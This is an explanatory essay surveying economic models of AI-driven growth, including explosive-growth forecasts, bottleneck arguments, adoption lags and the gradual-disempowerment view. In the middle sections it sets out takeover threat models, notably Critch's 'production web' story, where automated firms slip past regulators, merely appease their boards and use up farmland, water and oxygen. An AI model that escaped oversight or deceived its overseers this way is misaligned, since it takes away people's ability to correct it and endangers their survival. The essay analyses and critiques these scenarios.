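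The survey's conclusions about wages are its least certain. It compares robots to immigrants. If new workers of either kind have exactly the same skills as existing workers, wages don't change once investment has caught up. If their skills differ even slightly, people can specialise in what they do relatively well, and total wages rise. But wages may fall if robots become so profitable that investors stop buying the tools that make human workers productive, or if people and robots have to share the same land.

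There is also a special case in which growth is very fast and the labour share stays constant. Machines would have to build other machines without human help while people remained necessary to make consumer goods, in just the right proportion. Trammell and Korinek mention this mainly to show that it is possible.

All of this depends on machines being able to do nearly everything. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth would accelerate only after the vast majority of the economy's weak links had been automated, which could delay the large gains. Korinek also takes slow change seriously. AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth in the mildest of the three scenarios for 2030 that he and his colleagues describe.

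### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

Although the theory points strongly towards explosive growth, simulations can produce surprisingly modest numbers. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary futures that start from the same economy in 2025. In Tool World, AI can help workers and researchers but never replace them. In Agent World, AI agents can replace any of them, and each agent does the work of one to ten people.

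Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| | Average growth per year to 2045 | Median growth per year to 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. A few runs with enormous output pull this average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large. For comparison, an economy that grew 30 percent a year for the same twenty years would multiply its output by 190.

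The result is modest partly because Agent World limits investment in agents. In each run, the share of GDP spent on computing hardware is fixed somewhere between 0.3 and 10 percent, however profitable the agents become. In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, by contrast, all of the economy's savings can go into machines. Investors in a real market would probably put more money into agents if the returns were huge, so Agent World's limit may be too strict.

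Agents may also need a great deal of compute. Sytsma varies the number of agents that a unit of compute can support by a factor of a thousand, and this matters more than anything else in the model. Adding agents also doesn't raise output in proportion, because they still need buildings and ordinary machinery, whose share of income is fixed at 35 percent. When agents do nearly all the work, doubling their number without adding buildings or machinery raises output by only about 57 percent. New ideas also become harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

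A study's end date also matters. In Christiano's example of a takeoff, AI that tripled every year added little to growth until it began to rival human output. Agents that start as 0.1 percent of the workforce and double in number every two years would take twenty years to match the number of human workers, and a study that ended then would miss most of the growth.

Something similar happens in Sytsma's fastest runs. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of all researchers, but by 2045 it is growing at least 25 percentage points faster when they make up 90 percent or more. Technological progress in these runs slows until about 2040 because ideas are getting harder to find, and recovers only when there are enough agents to compensate. The low average over twenty years is therefore compatible with explosive growth at the end.

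In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster than Agent World because the agents are inefficient and short of compute. No run ends in disaster, since Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and work reliably for people. Agent World shows how replacing all workers could affect growth if no other kind of replacement followed.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson argued from history that the world economy has passed through a few long periods of fairly steady growth, separated by comparatively quick transitions to a much faster rate. The sequence is shown below, with his figures rounded.

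| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 1,000 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 67 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | about 3 weeks to 3 months | 67 to 250 times |

The last row divides 15 years by the two earlier speed-ups. A forager predicting industrial growth from past foraging would have been badly wrong, and Hanson thinks we could make the same mistake about what comes next.

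*The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy that might double about once a month. Its workers are "ems" (emulations), copies of particular human brains running on computers. Someone scans a good lawyer once and can then run a million copies of her. With so many workers, wages fall to roughly what it costs to run an em, and nearly all humans lose their jobs and have to live on investments or other income. But the ems have jobs, rent computing power, join firms and compete with one another.

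Hanson suggests that this era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in one year and 17 million-fold in two. The industrial economy, which doubles every 15 years, would need 180 years to grow 4,000-fold and 360 years to grow 17 million-fold.

Hanson expects a typical em to think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so an era lasting a year or two on the calendar would feel to it like one or two thousand years. That would be enough time for cities, professions and legal traditions to rise and decline. The era would look like an interruption if measured by the calendar, but like a whole age of history if measured by how much changed. There would still be an economy throughout, and that might be true of the next era too.

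Hanson's ems are also unusually well suited to a market economy. There are billions of them, and because they are copies of people, they have human motives and are used to working for pay. His scenario depends on somebody learning to copy brains before anyone can build equally capable AI another way, whereas AI companies have advanced by training systems on data. The doubling times don't depend on brain emulation, but the case that jobs and firms would survive is weaker if the workers are nothing like us.

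The forecast of such fast doubling rests on very little evidence. Three modes give only two speed-ups, which differ by a factor of almost four, so they give little idea of when the next would come or how large it would be. Estimates of output in the distant past are also mostly guesswork. Hanson himself said that the historical pattern only weakly suggested a new mode. His estimate that the em era would last a year or two is even less certain, since it also requires a guess about when that mode would give way to another.

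Economists also disagree about whether there were separate modes. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Michael Kremer in which growth gradually accelerated over a million years. More people had more ideas, which let them produce more food, which supported more people. This feedback ended in the industrial age, when population stopped keeping pace with output. Machines that could do all human work would restore it, because a richer economy could build more workers. This supports Hanson's expectation of much faster growth without relying on a pattern in three numbers. But we can't infer from it whether the economy would double in a month or in five years, because that depends on how long the machines take to build copies of themselves.

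## The view that a machine economy gradually displaces the human one

Researchers who model explosive growth mostly take for granted that machines would keep working for people. Some researchers accept that growth could be very fast but doubt that assumption. They expect people to hand one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until the part of the economy that serves human wants is too small to matter. This would not require anyone to seize power or any AI to deceive its operators. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for this view.

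### Why firms would stop waiting for people

Suppose two building companies compete for land. In one, an AI system prepares each offer and a manager approves it the next morning. In the other, the AI signs within a minute. If sellers take the first good offer, the slower company loses most of the deals, even if its manager approves every offer unchanged. Its directors can keep the approval step and accept that the company will shrink, or they can let the AI sign.

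Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure in investment, hiring and the choice of suppliers. Other incentives add to it. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must follow laws on minimum wages, safety and social insurance when they hire people, but few such rules cover AI. The journalist Chris Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that US taxes are about 25 percent of the cost of labour and about 5 percent of the cost of software and equipment. Students who expect AI to take over a profession may also not train for it, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire.

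But managers who must approve an AI's decisions also catch mistakes, and a company whose AI signs a ruinous contract will fall behind too. Competition will push companies to drop human approval only once they lose more by waiting for it than they would from the mistakes it prevents. The change may also begin with people and AI working together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous systems. If the people in those teams mostly adopt the AI's judgments, human influence could shrink while every company still has human staff.

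Companies run by AI might also trade mainly with one another and outgrow everyone else. Suppose this machine sector starts at 1 percent of output and grows by 30 percent a year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent.

| Year | Rest of the economy (start = 1) | Machine sector's share of output | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1% | 3% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 9% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 52% | 17% |
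| 30 | 2.4 | 92% | 28% |
| 40 | 3.3 | 99% | 30% |

After forty years the rest of the economy has more than tripled in size, yet it makes up only 1 percent of the total. That would hardly matter if people owned and controlled the machine sector, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would gradually lose the means to do so.

### Why economies, states and cultures serve people

A farmer on another continent grows coffee for you because you have money, and you probably have money because somebody needs your work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP. If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the money, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Strikes and boycotts would also lose much of their force.

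Governments also depend on people. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment brought in just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024, and 46 percent in the UK. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. It might not need them as soldiers or officials either. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated army might obey every order.

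Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil or other resources and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison but exaggerates in claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Oil money has given Saudis fairly comfortable lives, but they have little political say, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence. Norway found oil and remained a democracy, although it already had strong institutions and still taxes its workers heavily.

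The argument is most speculative about culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on. This limited the harm they could do, because a movement that ruined all its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, spread and read most of what circulates, a destructive ideology could thrive even if it ruined its human followers. For now, AI-written material needs a human audience to have much effect.

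Kulveit and colleagues argue that attempts by a government to correct a failing economy, or by voters to correct a failing government, can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody goes hungry, but people now rely on a government that no longer depends on them. If voters object, the companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government regulates AI-generated media to protect voters, it gains power over what those voters hear.

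*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal corporate form for AI agents, replies that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The objection is serious, because pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and politicians still court them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and human officials carry out the laws they vote for. In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to draft, interpret and enforce the laws.

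The worse outcome is absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI companies might outbid them for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable even if entertainment and medicine were nearly free.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, illustrated the argument about competition in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) with a story in which technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job, including settling quarrels among staff. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this "production web" needs nothing from companies outside it, and its human employees leave with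 generous retirement packages.

People live well at this stage of the scenario, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. The companies have switched to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so regulators can no longer trace their payments. Board members can't tell whether the software is serving humanity or merely appeasing it. Antitrust law doesn't help, because courts look for harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

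Critch tells the story two more times. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way, and Critch concludes that people would have to reduce the competitive pressure itself, because making one company or one AI system behave better would not be enough.

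Several readers thought the story tacitly assumed an ordinary failure of AI design. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it could compete as hard as any rival and still spend the proceeds as the shareholders wished. It would also warn the board and try to secure food and oxygen when they ran short. Keeping people alive would cost a rich machine economy very little, so a company that did so would hardly be at a disadvantage.

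Critch replied that boards would weaken the link themselves. At first a company's AI chief executive meets the board regularly to check what it wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board cancels some, knowing that the AI's decisions will fit its wishes a little less well. Every board would prefer that all boards stop doing this, but they can't agree to stop. Critch accepts that supporting humanity would take few resources in the long run, but thinks that companies with no aim beyond acquiring resources could gain a decisive advantage early on. He also warns against treating an almost perfect match with human values as perfect. If each of a million steps preserved 99.99 percent of the match, practically nothing would remain.

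That calculation assumes that the errors accumulate uncorrected. A board that noticed its company polluting the water supply could resume the meetings. The story is most convincing about the loss of oversight and least convincing about extinction, which requires nearly all companies to ignore an obvious disaster for years and nobody to be able to stop them. Critch himself considers extinction likely. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate, which is a personal judgment and not the output of a model, of a 50 percent chance that people gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050.

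### Whether an economy can run without human buyers

Many people find the production web implausible because production seems to need human customers, and people who lose their wages would struggle to buy what the machines make.

A mine can sell ore to a steelmaker, which sells steel to a robot manufacturer, which sells robots to the mine. If all three reinvest what they earn, they can grow without selling anything to households. Economists count the mine's purchase of robots in GDP, just as they count a family's purchase of a car. But investors pay for mines today because they expect someone to want the final product. They would have little reason to finance a circle of companies that never delivered anything to anyone outside it.

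Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answers that spending on ambitious projects is also demand. Jeff Bezos dreamed as a child of working on rockets, founded Amazon to earn the money for it, and now puts about $2 billion a year into his rocket company. If everybody spent their spare money on rockets or cancer research instead of films and fast cars, the economy would make different things but would not collapse. The same applies if an AI chooses the project, because an AI pursuing a cure for cancer, or a galaxy full of paperclip factories, would need laboratories, steel and electricity.

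One economically minded critic replied that intentions do matter. A person who spends her own money on rockets without hoping for a return is consuming. If every company on the stock market did the same with its shareholders' money, share prices would crash. Byrnes considers this a question of accounting. He compares it to a farm where the owner feeds slaves. Their food counts as a cost of production, like fuel for a tractor. If the owner freed them and paid wages that they spent on the same food, measured GDP would rise although the farm produced the same amount as before. The critic is right that a crash would hurt human shareholders, but it wouldn't stop AI systems that had their own money and wanted to keep building.

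In a separate essay, Jan Kulveit similarly argues that if AIs own capital and have goals of their own, their spending should count as consumption. Most economic models treat profit as a way to pay for human consumption and don't account for AI consumers.

Gordon Worley expects the economy to stay tied to human wants for at least a few years. He calls this period the Autofac Era, after a Philip K. Dick story about factories that copy themselves and deliver endless consumer goods. In his scenario, AI automates almost all mental work within about three years and almost all physical work a year or two later, and output doubles every one to three years. But the AI has no motives, so nothing happens unless a person wants it. People remain as owners, executives and above all consumers. Governments pay everyone an income from public investments so that companies still have customers.

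Worley reserves the term AGI for systems with their own source of motivation, so he doesn't apply it to such AI, though it would come close to AGI by definitions based only on ability. He gives a 70 percent chance that researchers will fail to build that kind of motivation within five years. He expects the Autofac Era to last five to ten years, and thinks it will most likely end when researchers succeed. He describes this as an informal model without much research behind it.

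Worley's claim that the economy needs many consumers doesn't follow from the plausible claim that tools would sit idle if nobody wanted anything. If a hundred people owned all the machines and wanted cities on Mars, the machines would have plenty to do even though everyone else had no money to spend. Worley's public income might be necessary to prevent misery or revolution, but not to keep the factories open.

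The disagreement with Byrnes and Kulveit depends on whether AIs have goals and whether they control resources. An AI can't buy anything without money, however much it wants, and a tool with an enormous budget buys what its owner wants as long as the owner can change its instructions. But if the owners tell an AI to reinvest all profits and expand, and later nobody can change the order, the AI might go on buying steel and land for decades, whether or not we would say it wants them. Worley accepts that his assumption would fail if a tool kept working with nobody left to use the results. The production web could therefore arise from AI with no desires in the human sense.

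### Assumptions that economic models leave unstated

Kulveit thinks the omission of AI buyers is one example of a wider problem. Economists reduce a complicated world to a few quantities and may not notice assumptions that have always held. One is that people's preferences are fairly stable. Kulveit compares humans living with far more capable AI to a five-year-old living with her parents. The child has wishes, but her parents can change many of them by explaining consequences or giving her new experiences. If AI could change adults' preferences to the same degree, a market could satisfy everyone's preferences without serving their interests.

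A market model also assumes that we can count the agents and tell one firm or worker from another. But a company can copy an AI system, merge two versions or run a thousand at once, and it isn't obvious whether those thousand are competitors or a single participant. *How to Count AIs* proposes a corporate form that would give courts a unit to count. Kulveit also questions whether economists can assume secure property, or rely on comparative advantage to protect human work.

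Byrnes objects to the usual division between labour and capital. AGI resembles capital because factories can make more of it, but it resembles labour because it can learn new jobs and start companies. A larger workforce finds more things worth doing, and larger production runs make goods cheaper. He argues that with AGI both would happen at once, so its price would never stabilise. Cheaper AGI would lead to more AGI, which would find new uses for itself and cheaper ways to make more. A commenter pointed out that supply and demand can balance on any given day while the price keeps changing, and that chips and electricity might run short. Byrnes expects AGI to find ways around such shortages before long.

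Kulveit illustrates how unstated assumptions can make a forecast unreliable by imagining ten of them, each with a 60 percent chance of being right. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 percent. This is a fair measure of the forecast's reliability only if a mistake in any one of them would overturn the result.

One reader of Kulveit's essay replied that forecasts of explosive growth and a falling labour share don't seem to depend on whether AIs are consumers or can influence what people want. That seems right, because machines that can do all the work raise output no matter who buys it, and AI buyers would make the human share even smaller. Claims about who would benefit from the growth are much more vulnerable to Kulveit's criticism. In response, Kulveit cited Acemoglu's forecast of modest gains from AI and Philip Trammell's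 essay on capital in the next century as work whose central assumptions he considers unstated and unlikely. He named Korinek as an economist who mostly avoids the problem.

### What people could notice and reverse

Gradual displacement would leave signs for years, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, people may get no useful warning before the economy ends. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. Governments could also track whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. In the table above, the machine sector's share has risen ninefold by year 10, although total growth is still only 5.5 percent.

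Deciding when to worry would be hard, because delegation is often harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people having lost meaningful influence, with no realistic way to get it back. A town that lets AI run its buses hasn't lost control if the council can still change the routes or replace the operator. A useful warning sign would therefore be how hard it is to reverse a decision to delegate. If automated companies supply 5 percent of a country's food, the government can close them after a bad year, but closing them when they supply 95 percent would cause a famine.

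Kulveit and colleagues propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI may own, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them gives up some growth and its rivals may not follow. *Position* urges governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

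Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes displacement worse but none that slows it, so people in their scenarios move towards catastrophe without resisting. He expects protest, counter-protest and differences between countries to lead to several paths, some of which would reverse. The expectation of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

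Some workers have already resisted automation. Dorrell describes how Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after nearly five months on strike, and how American dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups succeeded while their employers still needed them. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work, so workers would have the most power to resist before most of them had felt much harm.

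## The view that bottlenecks keep the human economy in place

Some economists expect employers to need human workers for decades, even if AI becomes superb at most kinds of work. They accept that AI is improving fast, but argue that production requires many different tasks and that a few slow ones can hold back the rest.

### How a few human tasks can limit all output

A restaurant that buys a machine able to cook ten thousand meals an hour can still sell only as many as its waiters can carry. Cooking and serving are complementary tasks, because more of one is worth little without more of the other. A simple formula applies the same idea to a whole economy:

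Y = 1 / ((1 − s)/X + s/L)

Y is total output, X is the output of tasks that machines do, L is the output of tasks that only people can do, and s is the weight of human tasks in production. X, L and Y all start at 1. If L stays at 1 while machines improve, the economy grows as follows.

| Machine output X | Total output if s = 0.5 | Total output if s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
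| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 16.8 |
| unlimited | 2 | 20 |

If human tasks have weight s in the economy, output can never exceed 1/s times its initial level. Unlimited machine output therefore only doubles the economy if s is 50 percent, and makes it twenty times as large if s is 5 percent.

The people who do the remaining tasks would earn well, because their work would be the scarce part of production. Their share of income in the formula is sY/L, which, with s at 0.05, starts at 5 percent, rises to 34 percent when X is 10 and 84 percent when X is 100, and approaches 100 percent as X grows further. In Restrepo's model, the labour share instead falls towards zero, because machines eventually work on every task that growth depends on.

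A twentyfold rise is still large, since an economy growing at 2 percent a year takes about 150 years to achieve it. If machines brought the economy close to that limit within ten years, growth would average almost 35 percent a year, so a bottleneck can still allow a decade of explosive growth.

Displaced workers can also raise the limit. Suppose people used to work evenly across all tasks, and everyone now moves into the 5 percent that machines can't do. Those tasks then have 20 times as many workers, so L rises to 20 and the limit rises from 20 to 400. Not everyone can retrain as an electrician or a nurse, so the true figure would be lower.

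The limit disappears once machines learn the remaining tasks, because L then no longer depends on the number of people. With s at 0.05 and X unlimited, raising L from 1 to 100 increases output from 20 to 2,000. Output can therefore boom suddenly when machines learn the last tasks, even after a long delay.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of one half. For any elasticity σ below one, the limit is (1/s)<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>. If s is 0.05, the limit is 3.6 when σ is 0.3 and 8,000 when σ is 0.75. When σ is one, there is no limit. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over the value of σ, which economists can estimate only from economies without AGI.

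### What past automation did to growth

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without a lasting change in that rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post about an article by Jones, makes the same point about computing power, which became about 100 million times cheaper in half a century. Perhaps the economy needed a steady supply of such inventions just to keep growing at 2 percent.

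Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much of past growth came from automation. They had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year machines took over a little under 2 percent of the tasks that people still did.

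Jones and Tonetti infer that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. But if businesses had handed no new tasks to machines after 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost, because the tasks people still did would have held output back.

Jones and Tonetti call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic" measurement, and their results depend heavily on it. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave that February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

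Business spending on computers is firmer evidence for bottlenecks. Information technology's share of income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, although businesses now use vastly more computing power. If computers could easily replace everything else, businesses would have spent a larger share of their money on them as they became cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, so even perfect technology brings small gains. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, and unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 2 percent. If AI provided unlimited amounts of all the work people can do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by about 18 percent. Conversable Economist cites another calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent. But these calculations hold everything else fixed, so displaced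 workers don't take up other tasks and nobody uses the free cognitive work to invent better robots.

### How slowly growth might accelerate

Jones and Tonetti's projections do include research. In their model, a larger economy funds more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both research and production. They run a cautious scenario, in which machines improve at the rate they have across US business since 1950, and a fast one, in which machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in the computer industry. In that industry, machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

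| | Cautious setting | Fast setting |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | explosive growth, but not for at least 75 years | explosive growth, with infinite income in the model before 2060 |

In the cautious setting, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been without acceleration. Growth then depends on what happens to the last human tasks. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. For the next 75 years, nobody could tell from the growth figures whether growth would eventually slow like this or explode.

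There is also a middle case, in which the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback between automation and new ideas in a number, Φ. When Φ is above one, growth explodes. When it is below one, long-run growth is

g = Φn / (1 − Φ),

where n is the rate of population growth. The cautious setting has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, so growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, though very slowly. That figure is extremely sensitive to Φ. A value of 0.90 would give 9 percent, and 0.98 would give 49 percent. In the fast setting, Φ is about 2.

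The projections are also still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a new run of the fast setting in which growth reaches 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates that growth rate to 2040.

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts that the model would give much faster growth with different assumptions about automation, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It disagrees with Jones and Tonetti mainly about robots. They think that for at least several more decades people will still look after confused dementia patients at night, rewire old buildings, run kindergartens and negotiate delicate deals. The blog expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. Other bottlenecks, such as energy, might then slow growth, but human labour mostly would not.

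Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, lists several things the model leaves out. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks. The model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so AI can't speed up its own development in particular. It also leaves out digital workers, whose number companies could increase through investment. Adding any of these would probably make growth faster. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

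### Which human tasks might be last

Jones gives radiology as an example of a job that survived automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Radiologists do other things besides reading scans, and automating three quarters of a job can make the rest more valuable. Uber drivers have worse prospects, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

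Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the scarce human task to be verification, or checking that an AI has done the right thing. Computing power makes it ever cheaper to have AI do a job, but the cost of checking the result depends on people's time and experience. They think chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code spread first because people can check the results quickly. For example, a person can judge a picture in seconds.

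Suppose an AI produces 1,000 bridge designs a day but a qualified engineer can check only two. If the law requires her signature, nobody can use the other 998, and her time becomes very valuable. Catalini and colleagues expect income to shift towards people who can verify work and firms that can insure its results.

However, they don't expect this arrangement to be stable. Junior engineers learn by doing routine calculations, so a firm that automates those calculations doesn't train the engineers who would later check designs. Senior engineers who write down how they judge a design provide training data for the machines that may replace them. A firm may also decide to build from unchecked designs if it earns the profit and other people bear most of the risk. Having a second AI check the designs might not help, because it could make the same mistakes as the first. Measured output could then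 grow explosively, but much of it would be things nobody really wanted.

Verification therefore keeps people necessary only where somebody can insist on it. A building authority can refuse to approve an unchecked bridge, but a company buying cheap software may not bother to have it checked. Catalini and colleagues want governments to pay for better verification and make firms liable for failures. They also expect AI to transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months.

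Physical work could also remain a human bottleneck. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute can do any task. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, drops this assumption, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that walking and gripping are easy for people but hard for machines. If an essential physical task needs infinite compute, people will always do it. Bara writes output as

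Y = A × C<sup>1−β</sup> × P<sup>β</sup>,

where C is cognitive work, P is physical work, A is general productivity and β is a number between 0 and 1. Workers then keep a share β of income however much compute there is. If β is one half, they receive half of all income for ever.

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of one, so the human task doesn't cap output. If β is one half and compute grows by 20 percent a year, output grows by about 10 percent a year. People could keep their wages in a booming economy.

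The result depends on whether the compute needed to automate physical work is infinite or merely very large. If it is finite and available compute keeps growing, machines eventually take over that work and the labour share falls to zero, as Restrepo predicts. In Bara's numerical example this takes about 92 years, but the calculation appears to treat an estimate of the world's computing capacity per second as a yearly total. With that corrected, it could take about six years, though the example has only half a million workers. An infinite requirement is also hard to believe, since humans do the same work with finite brains and a modest amount of energy.

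### Why adoption takes time

Even if AI can do a task perfectly, output won't change until somebody uses it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages. First, researchers develop a capability, such as a large language model. Then companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI. Next, early adopters use the product to make simple apps. Finally, people adapt their behavior to the technology, perhaps by having software made for each user.

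Each stage can take years. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the difference with a legal research tool. Building the tool from a language model is one step, and persuading law firms to adopt it throughout their work is another. A firm also has to learn when it can trust the tool, and may have to change how it trains staff and charges clients.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is separate from any forecast of when AGI will arrive. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by Narayanan, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), describes his view that advanced AI's effects would be slow, even if eventually transformative. According to Prospect, he and Kapoor expect most fields to take decades to change, even if language models keep improving quickly. One reason is safety, which they have studied in hospitals that tried to use AI to predict medical conditions.

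Earlier technologies fit this pattern. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars competed in a US government race more than 20 years ago, in 2005.

Cost can also delay adoption, especially in small firms. A factory that wants AI to inspect its products must pay to train the system before it can save money. It might recover that cost in months if it employs 500 inspectors, but perhaps never if it employs two. *AI and Scale* (2026) includes such fixed costs in a model of computer vision, the technology that lets machines interpret images. It projects that automation will reach 23 percent of US firms by 2035. These firms are mostly large and account for 60 percent of all employment, so the technology would reach the average worker much sooner than the average firm.

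In *Taking AGI Literally*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, argues that slow adoption would not delay explosive growth for long. He assumes that output could double every year if everyone made full use of AGI, but that adoption is so slow that closing half of any gap between actual and potential output takes 20 years. The table shows the results.

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth over the year |
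|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.24 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 46% |
| 7 | 128 | 6.8 | 79% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 97% |

Actual output ends up at about a twentieth of its potential. This sets the economy back by less than five years, though it sounds like a severe failure to adopt AGI.

The calculation assumes that businesses change faster when they have more to gain, closing about 3.5 percent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, even when potential output is a thousand times its starting level. But a hospital whose software became a thousand times better might not be able to retrain its staff a thousand times faster. However, AGI could do much of the adapting itself, and companies that started with AI could replace those that were slow to change. Slow adoption is most plausible while people still have to do the reorganising. The calculation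 also requires potential output to keep doubling, which depends on how fast machines can build more machines.

### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated what would happen if AI could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or roughly 20 percent a year, for at least ten years. Besiroglu gave this a 65 percent chance, and Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent.

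Clancy explained past growth with a simple model of invention. In it, machines take over 1 percent of the necessary tasks each year, which frees 1 percent of researchers to help with the rest. But discoveries keep getting harder, so each remaining task needs 1 percent more work. The two effects cancel out, and the economy keeps growing at 2 percent a year. Growth could explode only if automation became much faster or covered every task.

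Besiroglu expected automation to become much faster and probably to cover everything. Older machines automated small parts of production and required expensive changes to the rest, but AI that could do anything a person can do might take over many tasks at once. He also thought output could rise ten- or a hundredfold even if a quarter of tasks remained human. If all displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, the formula allows output to rise up to 16-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 256-fold at 0.75, which fits his estimate. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the limit is only about sevenfold.

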